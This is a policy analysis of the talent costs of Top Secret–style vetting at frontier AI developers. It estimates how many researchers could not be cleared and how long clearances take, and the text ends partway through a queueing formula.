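# The talent costs of intelligence-grade personnel vetting at frontier AI developers

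## What intelligence-grade vetting is and why AI developers face calls for it

Intelligence-grade vetting is personnel screening modelled on the US government's procedure for a Top Secret clearance. An applicant answers a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers, an official weighs the findings against set criteria, and monitoring continues for as long as the person has access. Governments built the system to keep spies, and people whom spies could pressure, away from state secrets. Some former officials, researchers and parts of the US government now want similar vetting at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

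The case for intelligence-grade vetting starts with theft by insiders. A developer's most valuable asset is its model's weights, a file of numbers that an employee with access could copy and hand to a foreign state. Vetting lowers this risk by catching some would-be thieves and deterring others from applying. But it also reduces how much research gets done. Some researchers cannot pass because they are not US citizens, others do less while they wait months for a decision, and others resign or never apply because they dislike the scrutiny. These losses could be unusually large in AI, where much of the American research workforce comes from abroad. Vetting is worthwhile only if the theft it prevents would do more harm than the loss of research, and nobody can measure either directly.

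### How a Top Secret clearance works

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. A company cannot grant one, and individuals cannot apply for one themselves. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), a guide for applicants published by the US research organisation RAND, divides the procedure into as many as six steps.

Vetting begins when a sponsor, either a federal agency or a contractor that already does classified work, offers someone a job that requires access to classified information and puts them forward. The offer usually depends on the person passing.

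The applicant then fills in the questionnaire, known for decades as the SF-86. It covers homes, jobs, schooling, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests, much of it going back seven or ten years. A researcher who grew up in Chengdu and later became a US citizen would list her parents there, the old friends she still talks to, her trips home and any foreign bank account. An applicant can be rejected for leaving out something that would not have hurt the application if disclosed.

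Next, the agency checks the form against credit, identity, citizenship and law-enforcement records. Some agencies then issue an interim clearance, which lets the person begin some of the work while the rest of the process continues. The agency can withdraw it at any time. How many months of work an employer loses depends heavily on whether interim clearances are available.

An investigator then verifies the form, collects records and interviews referees and other contacts. For a Top Secret clearance, the investigator also interviews the applicant and goes back over any gaps or discrepancies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, conducts more than 95 percent of these investigations.

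The fifth step is adjudication, at which a trained official in the sponsoring agency reads the file and decides. The standard is Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2017. It has thirteen guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behaviour
- personal conduct
- financial considerations
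- alcohol consumption
- drug involvement
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling of protected information
- outside activities
- use of information technology

The adjudicator considers the whole person, so a problem under one guideline does not settle the case. Relevant factors include how serious the problem was, how long ago it happened and what has changed since. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favour of national security, which means against the applicant.

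Foreign influence is the guideline most likely to cause problems for AI researchers. It covers relatives, friends, money or property abroad that could expose someone to pressure, and the country matters a great deal. An adjudicator will worry less about a brother who teaches in Toronto than about one who works for a state laboratory in Shenzhen. A separate guideline, foreign preference, covers conduct that puts another country's interests ahead of those of the United States, though a second passport does not disqualify anyone by itself.

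Some agencies also require a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination. The CIA and the National Security Agency are the best-known users of the polygraph, but many people with Top Secret clearances have never taken one. Walsh and colleagues point out that agencies also differ in the risks they will accept, so one may turn down a person whom another would clear.

Successful applicants then enter continuous vetting, in which an automated system checks them against databases covering, among other things, terrorism, foreign travel, criminal activity, credit and suspicious financial transactions. Until recently, the government instead reinvestigated cleared staff every five to ten years. Staff must also report changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour by colleagues, and they update the questionnaire every five years. A cleared person sees a given secret only if their work requires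 it.

Under a 1995 executive order, only US citizens are eligible for a security clearance. Agencies can make narrow exceptions for foreigners with rare expertise, but not for access to Top Secret information.

A private company can copy only part of the government's vetting process. Model weights are not classified, so agencies ordinarily have no grounds to sponsor clearances for the people who handle them. Developers also lack investigators with access to intelligence databases, where evidence that a foreign service has recruited someone is most likely to be found. "Clearances for AI labs" can therefore mean two different policies. The government could vet the staff itself, and would probably apply its citizenship rule. Or the developer could run its own version, with a questionnaire, interviews and criteria borrowed from SEAD-4. The developer's version could admit foreign nationals, but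 it would be worse at detecting professional spies. Government help could narrow that gap, and NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, lists assistance with personnel vetting among the things agencies may offer AI companies.

### What there is to steal

Training a model uses enormous amounts of data and computing power to produce its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. RAND's study of how to protect weights (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The stolen copy runs without the developer's safeguards and monitoring.

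The same study introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers a system could probably stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL2 professionals who make opportunistic attempts. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the routine operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks to a system at SL2, which is not designed to stop them. At SL3 the developer runs an insider-threat programme, and at SL4 a more advanced one with occasional tests of employees' integrity. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to the government's rules for Top Secret information held in special compartments, which in government include clearing everyone with access. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that getting there would probably take help from the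 national security community.

Much of what RAND recommends against insider threats has little to do with anyone's background. At SL3, its researchers stress reducing the number of people with authorised access to the weights and making the rest work through software that does not let them copy the file. A developer can also watch for large transfers, since a frontier model already took up terabytes of storage in 2024.

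Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. RAND, which left them outside its study, notes that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and that many more people need to know it. Limits on data transfer can't prevent this. A developer worried mainly about weights can confine deep vetting to the few people who can reach them. One that is equally worried about insights has to consider vetting most of its research staff, which raises the cost.

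### Four groups that the debate mixes up

Much of the public argument about "foreign talent" mixes up four overlapping groups. Foreign-born people were born outside the United States, and many are now US citizens. Foreign-educated people earned a degree abroad, whatever their citizenship. Foreign nationals, as the term is used here, are not US citizens. Under US export law, a "foreign person" is someone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee.

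Each term leads to a different policy. Clearances require citizenship, so they exclude foreign nationals, including green-card holders. Export rules restrict the release of controlled technology to foreign persons, a category that does not include green-card holders. If a company releases such technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Four hypothetical employees show how the categories differ.

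| Employee | Foreign-born | Foreign-educated | Foreign national | Foreign person | May seek a Top Secret clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalised US citizen born in China, with US degrees | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| US-born citizen with an Oxford doctorate | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Indian citizen with a green card, educated in Delhi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| French citizen on a US work visa, educated in Paris | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

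The last column shows only who may enter the vetting process. The naturalised citizen in the first row could still fail because of family in China, or wait a long time during the investigation.

Confusing the groups can badly distort an estimate. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which argues against excluding foreign staff, cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The center found that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure is good evidence that American AI depends on people from abroad, but it overstates the share who could not seek a clearance, because it includes both citizens in the table.

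### What developers do now

AI developers already screen their staff, but much less thoroughly than a Top Secret investigation would. Like most large US employers, they can buy a background check that verifies a person's identity, degrees and past jobs and looks for a criminal record. Such a check can expose an invented career, but it is unlikely to show that a genuine engineer with a clean record has agreed to help a foreign intelligence service.

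Developers have therefore begun to build security departments with people from the intelligence world. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22 over the same period in 2026, up from nine in all of 2025. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. Reuters compiled the figures from data held by Revelio Labs, a workforce-tracking company, and they depend on which job titles count as counterintelligence.

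*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays *Financial Times* reporting that Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but did not describe the vetting. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

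Several incidents prompted the spending, including the arrest in autumn 2026 of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a conference room. Anthropic also warned in its share-listing documents that people using false identities had applied to work there, and that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they join. Vetting during hiring mostly helps with false identities. Pressure on employees can begin years later, when someone approaches a previously loyal employee or threatens their family, and addressing it requires monitoring or a trusted place to report the approach.

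At least one developer has been through some of the government's own vetting. DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects, after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A facility clearance applies to the company, and each employee on a classified project still needs a personal one, so it doesn't show that DCSA has vetted Anthropic's research staff as a whole.

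### Who wants more, and why

The best-known early call for much stricter vetting came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner expected AI to become decisive for military power within a few years and thought security at the leading developers was far too weak to keep their work from China. He proposed measures including extreme vetting and clearances, constant monitoring, strict compartmentalization of information, and research inside secure facilities. He worried as much about the theft of algorithmic insights as of model weights, so his proposal covers many more people than the few who can copy a model.

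Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that such measures would slow American research. If they slowed each developer by 10 percent, a company acting alone would fall behind its competitors and would rather not adopt them. But if every American developer adopted them, the country would keep 90 percent of its progress as a lead over China, which he thought far better than moving at full speed while everything leaked. This is a sound argument for common rules if the numbers are roughly right. But the 10 percent was an illustration, as was the assumption that everything leaks without the measures and nothing leaks with them. The comparison would be much less favourable if vetting shut out a third of the senior researchers or stopped only some of the theft. Some of the excluded researchers could also move to China and speed up its research, which would shrink the lead further.

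Calls from government have since grown louder. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). That complaint concerns the government's performance as much as the companies'. According to press reports cited by Just Security, administration officials had also floated barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models, until industry objected. Such a ban would go further than vetting because it would exclude foreign employees regardless of their conduct.

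In court papers filed in March 2026, the Pentagon cited Anthropic employees with ties to China as a security concern. The dispute began early that year, when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that forbade the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from certain defence work, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. Some of the concern about employees with ties to China comes from a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and from Beijing's ability to put pressure on relatives who still live in China.

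The filing should be read cautiously as evidence about Anthropic's staff, because it came in the middle of a lawsuit, after the department had already acted. According to the court, the four-page memorandum behind the designation dealt with Anthropic's supposed ability to alter its models and with its conduct during the negotiations and in the press. On 27 August the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and found that "trust" was the only factor unique to the company on which the government still relied. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to a designation under a separate statute, holding that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. In October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights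 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Whatever the result, a developer that wants defence contracts now has reason to expect questions about where its employees come from.

### The case against

Opponents of strict vetting accept that foreign states are trying to steal from AI developers. They argue, however, that the United States leads in AI partly because it attracts researchers from elsewhere, so a policy that drives them away damages the lead it is supposed to protect. Just Security makes this case and adds that China is the main alternative destination, with state programmes that recruit researchers from abroad, including some with no previous ties to the country. On this view, when vetting rejects or discourages a researcher, the American developer loses them and a competitor may gain them. The strength of the argument depends heavily on how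 often that would happen.

The proposed alternative would match scrutiny to the harm a person could do. Most employees would face little more than a check of their legal status and a search of government lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests involving dangerous weapons would have their foreign contacts reviewed more closely. The few who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from SEAD-4 and continuous vetting. The SL5 Standard, a draft set of rules for the top security level, also grades vetting by access. Nationality alone would not decide any of these reviews, although export law could still require a licence before some foreign staff did particular work.

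Graded vetting comes fairly close to what Aschenbrenner wanted for people who can copy the weights. The disagreement is sharper over everyone else, especially researchers who don't handle the weights but know how the next model works. Most of them would be only lightly checked. That is reasonable if their knowledge spreads anyway through publications and job changes, but risky if a few closely held methods account for much of a developer's lead.

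## Counting the researchers who could not be cleared

If the US government vetted a developer's staff under its present rules, it would exclude everyone who is not a US citizen and any citizens whom adjudicators turned down. No developer publishes the size of either group, so people who argue about the policy quote counts of AI researchers from abroad, which are easier to make. Converting those counts into an ineligible share requires estimating how many of the people from abroad have since become citizens and how many citizens an agency would refuse.

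### What the published counts measure

The most quoted figure, that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated, comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 report from Georgetown's CSET. Its analysts took AI papers that researchers at US institutions published between 2010 and 2021 and listed the 100 people with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines the two. The lists overlapped, so they contained 217 people in total. The analysts searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and biographies for signs that a person had been born, attended high school or taken a degree outside the United States. They found such signs for 152 people and did not count doubtful cases, so the true share may be a little higher. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14.

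These 217 people do not look much like the research staff of a frontier AI developer. About 74 percent worked mainly at universities while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired by September 2022, when CSET checked. Most of those from abroad had probably arrived before 2010. People who have been in the country that long are far more likely to have become citizens than an engineer who finished a doctorate in 2022. CSET makes no claim about anyone's immigration status.

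Conference papers give a younger sample. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, accepts roughly a fifth to a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank at the Paulson Institute, sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022 and used the country of each person's first degree as a stand-in for origin. The Economist applied the same method to a random 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. For authors working at US institutions, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2019 shares, and VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* gives the 2022 shares.

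| NeurIPS authors at US institutions | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from the United States | 31% | 37% | about 35% |
| First degree from China | 27% | 38% | about 35% |
| First degree from elsewhere | 42% | 25% | about 30% |

In all three years, between 63 and 69 percent of the US-based authors had taken their first degree abroad. The Chinese share is much higher among authors worldwide than among those based in the US. Half of the researchers who presented at the 2025 conference began their careers in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, but most of them now work there too. A developer in San Francisco hires mainly from the US-based pool, so the worldwide figure overstates its dependence on Chinese graduates.

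Just Security credits MacroPolo with a finding that 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China. The figure appears on a web page headed *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled version 3.0, and is best left out of any estimate. MacroPolo announced when it closed that no new work would appear on its site. The page also contradicts the think tank's own results. It reports that 16 percent of China-educated researchers worked in China in 2019, whereas the original study found 37 percent. The last genuine edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), found that 47 percent of authors took their first degree in China, so the share would have had to drop to 38 percent in 2024 and jump to 50 percent a year later. The genuine data for 2022 do include a figure of 38 percent, but it is the Chinese share of authors in the United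 States.

Even the sound figures classify people by where they studied as undergraduates. A woman from Shanghai who enrolled at Berkeley at 18 and still holds a Chinese passport counts as American. A man with a first degree from Tsinghua University who became a US citizen in 2012 still counts as Chinese. The second kind of error is probably more common, so the conference shares probably overstate the number of non-citizens.

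### Evidence from inside the companies

The best company figure comes from Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, reported that she told a 2025 conference, "Roughly half of our research team aren't U.S. persons". Export law counts green-card holders as US persons, so if Mulligan used the term in that sense, non-citizens would make up more than half of the research team. If she meant "not American", they would make up about half. She was speaking off the cuff about OpenAI's culture, and her "research team" may include people in offices abroad. But she works on the company's dealings with the government, where the legal term matters, and no other public figure for a developer is based on legal status.

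Mulligan returned to the subject at an event on Capitol Hill in April 2026. According to a *Washington Post* article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), she said that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not US citizens, including some Chinese nationals, and that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. Most of those 300 researchers work for employers other than OpenAI.

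Published team lists suggest a lower share. The Economist looked up 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Among US-based conference authors, people with Chinese first degrees make up a little over half of those with foreign first degrees. If the same were true at OpenAI, fewer than 30 percent of the GPT-5 contributors would have taken their first degree abroad, well below Mulligan's "half". Part of the gap exists because the list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, and because the degree count misses Chinese researchers who studied only in the United States. OpenAI may also hire more from Europe, Israel and India than the conference data would suggest. But when Meta set up its superintelligence lab in 2025, half of the lab's researchers came from China, according to a leaked staff list.

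Visa filings cannot show what share of a developer's workforce is foreign. The Labor Department publishes the applications that employers make before hiring someone on an H-1B, the main work visa for skilled staff. These records show that a developer sponsors foreign workers and what it pays them, but an employer can file several applications for one employee. The records also leave out people on O-1 visas for extraordinary ability, recent graduates working on student visas, and green card holders.

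Developers could quickly count their own employees who are not US citizens. US employers must keep a Form I-9 for each person they hire, on which the employee declares whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. A developer could total these declarations and correct for people who have naturalised since they joined.

### How many have become citizens

Almost everyone who naturalises must first hold a green card for five years, or three if married to a US citizen. Getting the green card can take much longer, because US law limits how many people from each country may receive one each year. CSET found in 2022 that a Chinese applicant in the usual category for people with advanced degrees waited about four years. Indian applicants whose cases the government was then reviewing had waited at least 11 years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank,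 projected that Indians who joined the queue in 2018 would wait 54 years.

A Chinese student who began a five-year doctorate in the United States in 2015, applied for a green card on graduating in 2020 and waited four years for it could apply for citizenship in 2029. An Indian student on the same schedule, but with an 11-year wait, could not apply until 2036. Star researchers can use a category for extraordinary ability, where the queues are usually shorter, and marrying an American also shortens the path. But under the ordinary rules, most people from China or India who finished a doctorate in the past ten years cannot yet be citizens.

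Few of these researchers lack US citizenship because they went home. CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work* reported that more than 80 percent of international AI doctoral graduates stay in the United States for at least five years. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had left for other countries. About 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of the top AI doctoral programmes told CSET that they planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship once eligible.

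Some researchers with green cards will still not become US citizens, because China and India withdraw their nationality from people who take another. A researcher from either country who naturalises needs a visa or a special permit to visit her parents there.

Nobody has published a naturalisation rate for AI researchers. According to Census Bureau surveys, about half of all foreign-born US residents are citizens. That is a reasonable ceiling, because the typical immigrant has lived in the country much longer than the typical foreign-born researcher at an AI company. A rate between 15 and 35 percent seems plausible for frontier developers. The lower end fits a company that hires mostly new graduates from China and India, and the upper end fits one with many senior staff or many Europeans, who rarely face long green-card queues.

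### What the clearance rules require

Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, reserves clearances for citizens but also forbids discrimination by national origin. A citizen born in China may therefore apply on the same terms as one born in the United States, though their investigations are likely to differ.

The order's narrow exception for foreigners with rare expertise, the Limited Access Authorization, grants access for one project and is not a clearance. Investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life, and the person may see only material that the United States would be willing to release to their country of citizenship. The Pentagon's rules for contractors cap this access at Secret and exclude most intelligence information.

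This exception would help few AI researchers. A British or Canadian citizen with ten years of traceable history in friendly countries could qualify for some work at the Secret level. A Chinese citizen could not realistically qualify for anything, because an agency would not release to China the material it wanted to protect. If the government decided to treat the weights of frontier models like Top Secret information, the exception would help nobody.

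Adjudicators assess citizens with family abroad under the foreign influence guideline in SEAD-4. An applicant can argue that the relative has no link to the foreign government, that they seldom speak, or that her ties to the United States are strong enough that she would resolve any conflict in its favour. A naturalised researcher with a house, a spouse and children in California has a good case on the last point. But in appeals by defence contractors' employees, Pentagon judges have held that someone with close relatives in a hostile country bears a very heavy burden of persuasion.

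A second citizenship becomes a problem only if it creates a real conflict with US interests or the applicant tries to hide it. Failing to disclose a foreign passport can count against an applicant, as can using one to enter or leave the United States. Since China and India do not allow dual nationality, dual citizenship mostly concerns US citizens with ties to Europe, Canada, Israel and similar places, and the foreign influence guideline is also less likely to count against them.

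### How often agencies refuse citizens

In the 2010s, the Director of National Intelligence reported to Congress that clearance denial rates at the main intelligence agencies ranged from below 1 percent to the high single digits. A developer with similar rates would expect to lose only a few of every hundred researchers who are citizens.

The denial rate for security clearances would probably understate how many researchers could not be cleared. People who expect trouble tend not to apply for jobs that need a clearance, and sponsors drop weak candidates before an official can refuse them. Many others withdraw partway through and are not counted as denials. The applicants who remain are mostly Americans by birth, often with military service and few relatives abroad. A developer that required clearances of its existing staff would put forward a very different group, including many people with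 parents in China.

The published rates do not separate naturalised citizens from the rest, so any rate for them is a judgement. It should be several times the general rate for those with family in China, Russia or Iran, and close to the general rate for those with family in Canada or Germany. The estimate below uses 5 to 25 percent for naturalised AI researchers as a group and 2 to 8 percent for US-born staff. The higher rates partly allow for withdrawals. The time people spend waiting for these decisions is a separate problem.

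### Judging by residence instead of citizenship

The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its London headquarters, has no general citizenship requirement for vetting. Applicants normally need a period of UK residence instead, because officials can check little about a person who has just arrived. Security Check, the level for regular access to Secret material, normally requires five years. Developed Vetting, the nearest equivalent of a US Top Secret clearance, normally requires ten. Officials may accept shorter periods case by case.

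Nationality still matters in British vetting. The intelligence agencies hire only British citizens, the civil service reserves some posts for nationals, and officials mark some documents for British eyes only. Vetting officers also look at foreign relatives and loyalties, much as American officers do. But an Indian engineer who has worked in London for 11 years can at least enter the vetting process.

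A ten-year residence rule in the United States would have made both of the doctoral students described above eligible for clearance in 2025, four years before the Chinese graduate could apply for citizenship and 11 years before the Indian one could. All 87 of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still in the country would have met a five-year rule by that year. But the British approach would do little for new hires. Someone who began a doctorate in 2022 would have to wait until 2032 for the equivalent of Developed Vetting, and a famous professor recruited from Zurich would have to wait ten years after arriving. A residence rule would therefore exclude recent arrivals instead of foreign nationals, and recent arrivals are often the people a developer most wants to hire.

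A president could change the US rule without Congress by amending an executive order, but this would be very hard politically because agencies would have to let citizens of other countries, including rivals, read American secrets. A developer that ran its own vetting could adopt the British idea without a new clearance rule, although employment law limits how far it can treat people differently based on citizenship.

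### Faster citizenship

In April 2026, Mulligan proposed an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign staff at AI companies, whom she called a "national strategic asset". The proposal would leave the clearance rules unchanged but make more people eligible under them. Security officials would get staff they can investigate by their normal methods, and developers would keep people they might otherwise lose.

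Immigration law already lets the government naturalise up to five people a year without the usual years of residence if they have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence. Congress could raise that limit or create a new category for AI researchers. A broader exemption would need legislation because the five-year wait after a green card is set in statute.

Most of the detailed proposals address the stage before citizenship. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes 11 recommendations, including adding AI jobs to a list of shortage occupations with simpler paperwork, letting people renew visas without leaving the country, and reissuing more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorised but nobody used. None of them would shorten the time it takes to go from a green card to citizenship.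 They would still help, because the wait for a green card is the longest part of the process for an Indian researcher.

Recent policy has mostly gone the other way. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, lists closer scrutiny of citizenship applicants' moral character among the administration's measures. The "Gold Card" offers a faster green card decision to anyone who pays $1 million, but per-country limits may still leave Chinese and Indian buyers waiting years.

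Even a generous pathway to citizenship would not make everyone clearable. A researcher from Chengdu could become a citizen, but her parents would still live there, and investigators would still struggle to verify what she did there before she left. The Pentagon ran into this problem with MAVNI, a programme that from 2009 recruited more than 10,000 foreigners with medical or language skills and offered them quick citizenship. Early recruits became citizens quickly, but the government still had doubts about their backgrounds. In 2016 the Pentagon stopped enlisting people over security concerns and ordered extra checks on those who had already signed up, many of whom spent years in limbo.

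Some researchers would also decline the offer, which would require Chinese and Indian nationals to give up the passport they were born with. If half of a developer's non-citizens accepted and agencies then refused clearance to a quarter of those, 37 or 38 of every 100 non-citizens would end up cleared. That would be a big improvement on none, but it would take some years and still leave most of them without a clearance.

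### A range for the ineligible share

The table divides a developer's US-based research staff into people from abroad and people from the United States, subtracts those who have naturalised from the first group, and adds the citizens whom an agency would refuse. All figures are percentages. The refusal and naturalisation rates are judgements, for the reasons given above.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
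|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff who came from abroad | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Share of those who have naturalised | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| Non-citizens, as a share of all research staff | 39 | 49 | 60 |
| Refusal rate for US-born staff | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Refusal rate for naturalised staff | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Refused citizens, as a share of all research staff | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total who could not be cleared** | **41** | **53** | **65** |

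The central estimate for non-citizens, 49 percent, matches the looser reading of Mulligan's remark, and the high estimate matches the stricter one. The GPT-5 list suggests that the non-citizen share on some teams could fall below the low estimate, especially teams with many product and engineering staff hired in the United States. Offices abroad need a separate count because almost nobody in them would be a US citizen.

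The total depends mainly on how many researchers have naturalised. Each ten-point rise in the naturalisation rate lowers the non-citizen share by six or seven points, while doubling both refusal rates in the central column adds only about four points to the total. Refusals would still matter a great deal to the people refused, who would mostly be naturalised staff with family in China. Without a developer's own records, a reasonable planning assumption is that 40 to 65 percent of its US-based researchers could not get a Top Secret clearance, with a little over half as the best single guess.

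## Estimating how long clearances would take

If the range above is right, agencies could clear between a third and three-fifths of a developer's US-based researchers, but those researchers would still have to wait for a decision. In the latest figures DCSA gave its industry committee, company employees waited an average of 243 days (about eight months) for a Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. ClearanceJobs published the breakdown by stage.

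| Stage (average days, company staff) | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation: submitting and accepting the forms | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| **Total** | **197** | **243** |

Adjudication now takes longer than investigation at both levels. News about "the backlog" can therefore mislead, because the backlog DCSA publishes counts investigations. Even if investigations took no time, a company would still wait nearly five months for a Top Secret decision.

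Other official figures are lower, partly because agencies used to report only the fastest 90 percent of cases, a method Congress set in 2004. Government-wide figures also include federal employees, who seem to get decisions sooner than company staff. In the last quarter of 2025, the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases took 227 days for company staff, according to ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance Q1 2026 update* (2026). The government-wide figure was 205 days that quarter and fell to 148 in early 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform, wants to reach 75 days.

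Government statistics for 2020 to 2024 make waits for clearances look shorter than they were. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, checked timeliness figures from seven agencies for the spring of 2024 and found 86 percent of them inaccurate, a third by 20 percent or more (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). Most of the errors came from a calculation method that broke the government's own guidance. Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from October 2024 onwards.

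### The slowest cases

Averages understate the wait for the slowest cases, which would probably include many researchers who have lived in several countries. No agency publishes a figure for these cases, but one can be calculated from published averages. For April to June 2026, the Performance Accountability Council reported that investigations in the tier that includes Top Secret averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 percent and 82 days for all cases. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged about 217 days (0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 217 = 82). The same calculation gives about 129 days for the tier that includes Secret.

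Adding the usual 20 days for initiation and 126 for adjudication brings a slow Top Secret case to about a year. It could easily take longer, since the adjudicator probably has more to consider in a file that took seven months to assemble.

Intelligence agencies require extra examinations, and their whole clearance process takes nine to twelve months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. Estimates for a policy modelled on those agencies should start from that figure instead of DCSA's eight months.

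### What moves the backlog

In *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*, Overbaugh (2026), then DCSA's acting director, told Congress that the number of unfinished investigations peaked at 725,000 in April 2018, stood at just over 290,000 in September 2024 and fell to about 100,000, the lowest ever, in January 2026. By the end of June it had risen to 121,000.

Waiting times have broadly followed the backlog. When it was near 300,000 in 2024, Top Secret investigations took an average of 169 days, against a goal of 80, according to Federal News Network's *DCSA ‘tiger team’ digs into growing background investigations backlog*. DCSA set up the "tiger team" that year to find out why investigations were so slow, and credits its changes for much of the fall that followed. A federal hiring freeze for much of 2025 probably helped too, by reducing new cases.

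The backlog rose in 2026 partly because the military, civilian agencies and companies all made more requests. DCSA also had more follow-up work from the continuous vetting of people who already hold clearances. An alert about an arrest or a large debt sometimes needs an investigator, and the number of such cases waiting rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). A wider count that seems to include these cases put the backlog above 152,000.

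Continuous vetting is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of the whole vetting system that began in 2018. Continuous vetting has almost eliminated the routine reinvestigations that used to take up investigators' time, but it has also created work. Alerts that need review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 by the spring of 2025, according to a GAO director's testimony, *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026).

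The reform depends on a computer system called National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which the Pentagon began developing after hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people in 2015. The Pentagon expected to finish NBIS in 2019 but now plans to finish developing it in fiscal 2027 and switch off the old systems a year later. Czyz puts spending on NBIS and the old systems at $2.4 billion through 2024, with another $2.2 billion projected through 2031. Completion of the whole reform has been delayed from 2026 to 2028, and GAO still doesn't consider the NBIS schedule reliable.

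NBIS should eventually let software approve simple cases so that adjudicators can concentrate on difficult ones. A researcher with parents in Chengdu would not be a simple case, so she would benefit only from adjudicators having more time. A policy that takes effect before 2028 should assume current processing times.

### Adding AI staff to the queue

A simple formula, known in queueing theory as Little's law, gives a first estimate of the wait:

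**waiting time in months ≈ backlog ÷ cases closed per month**

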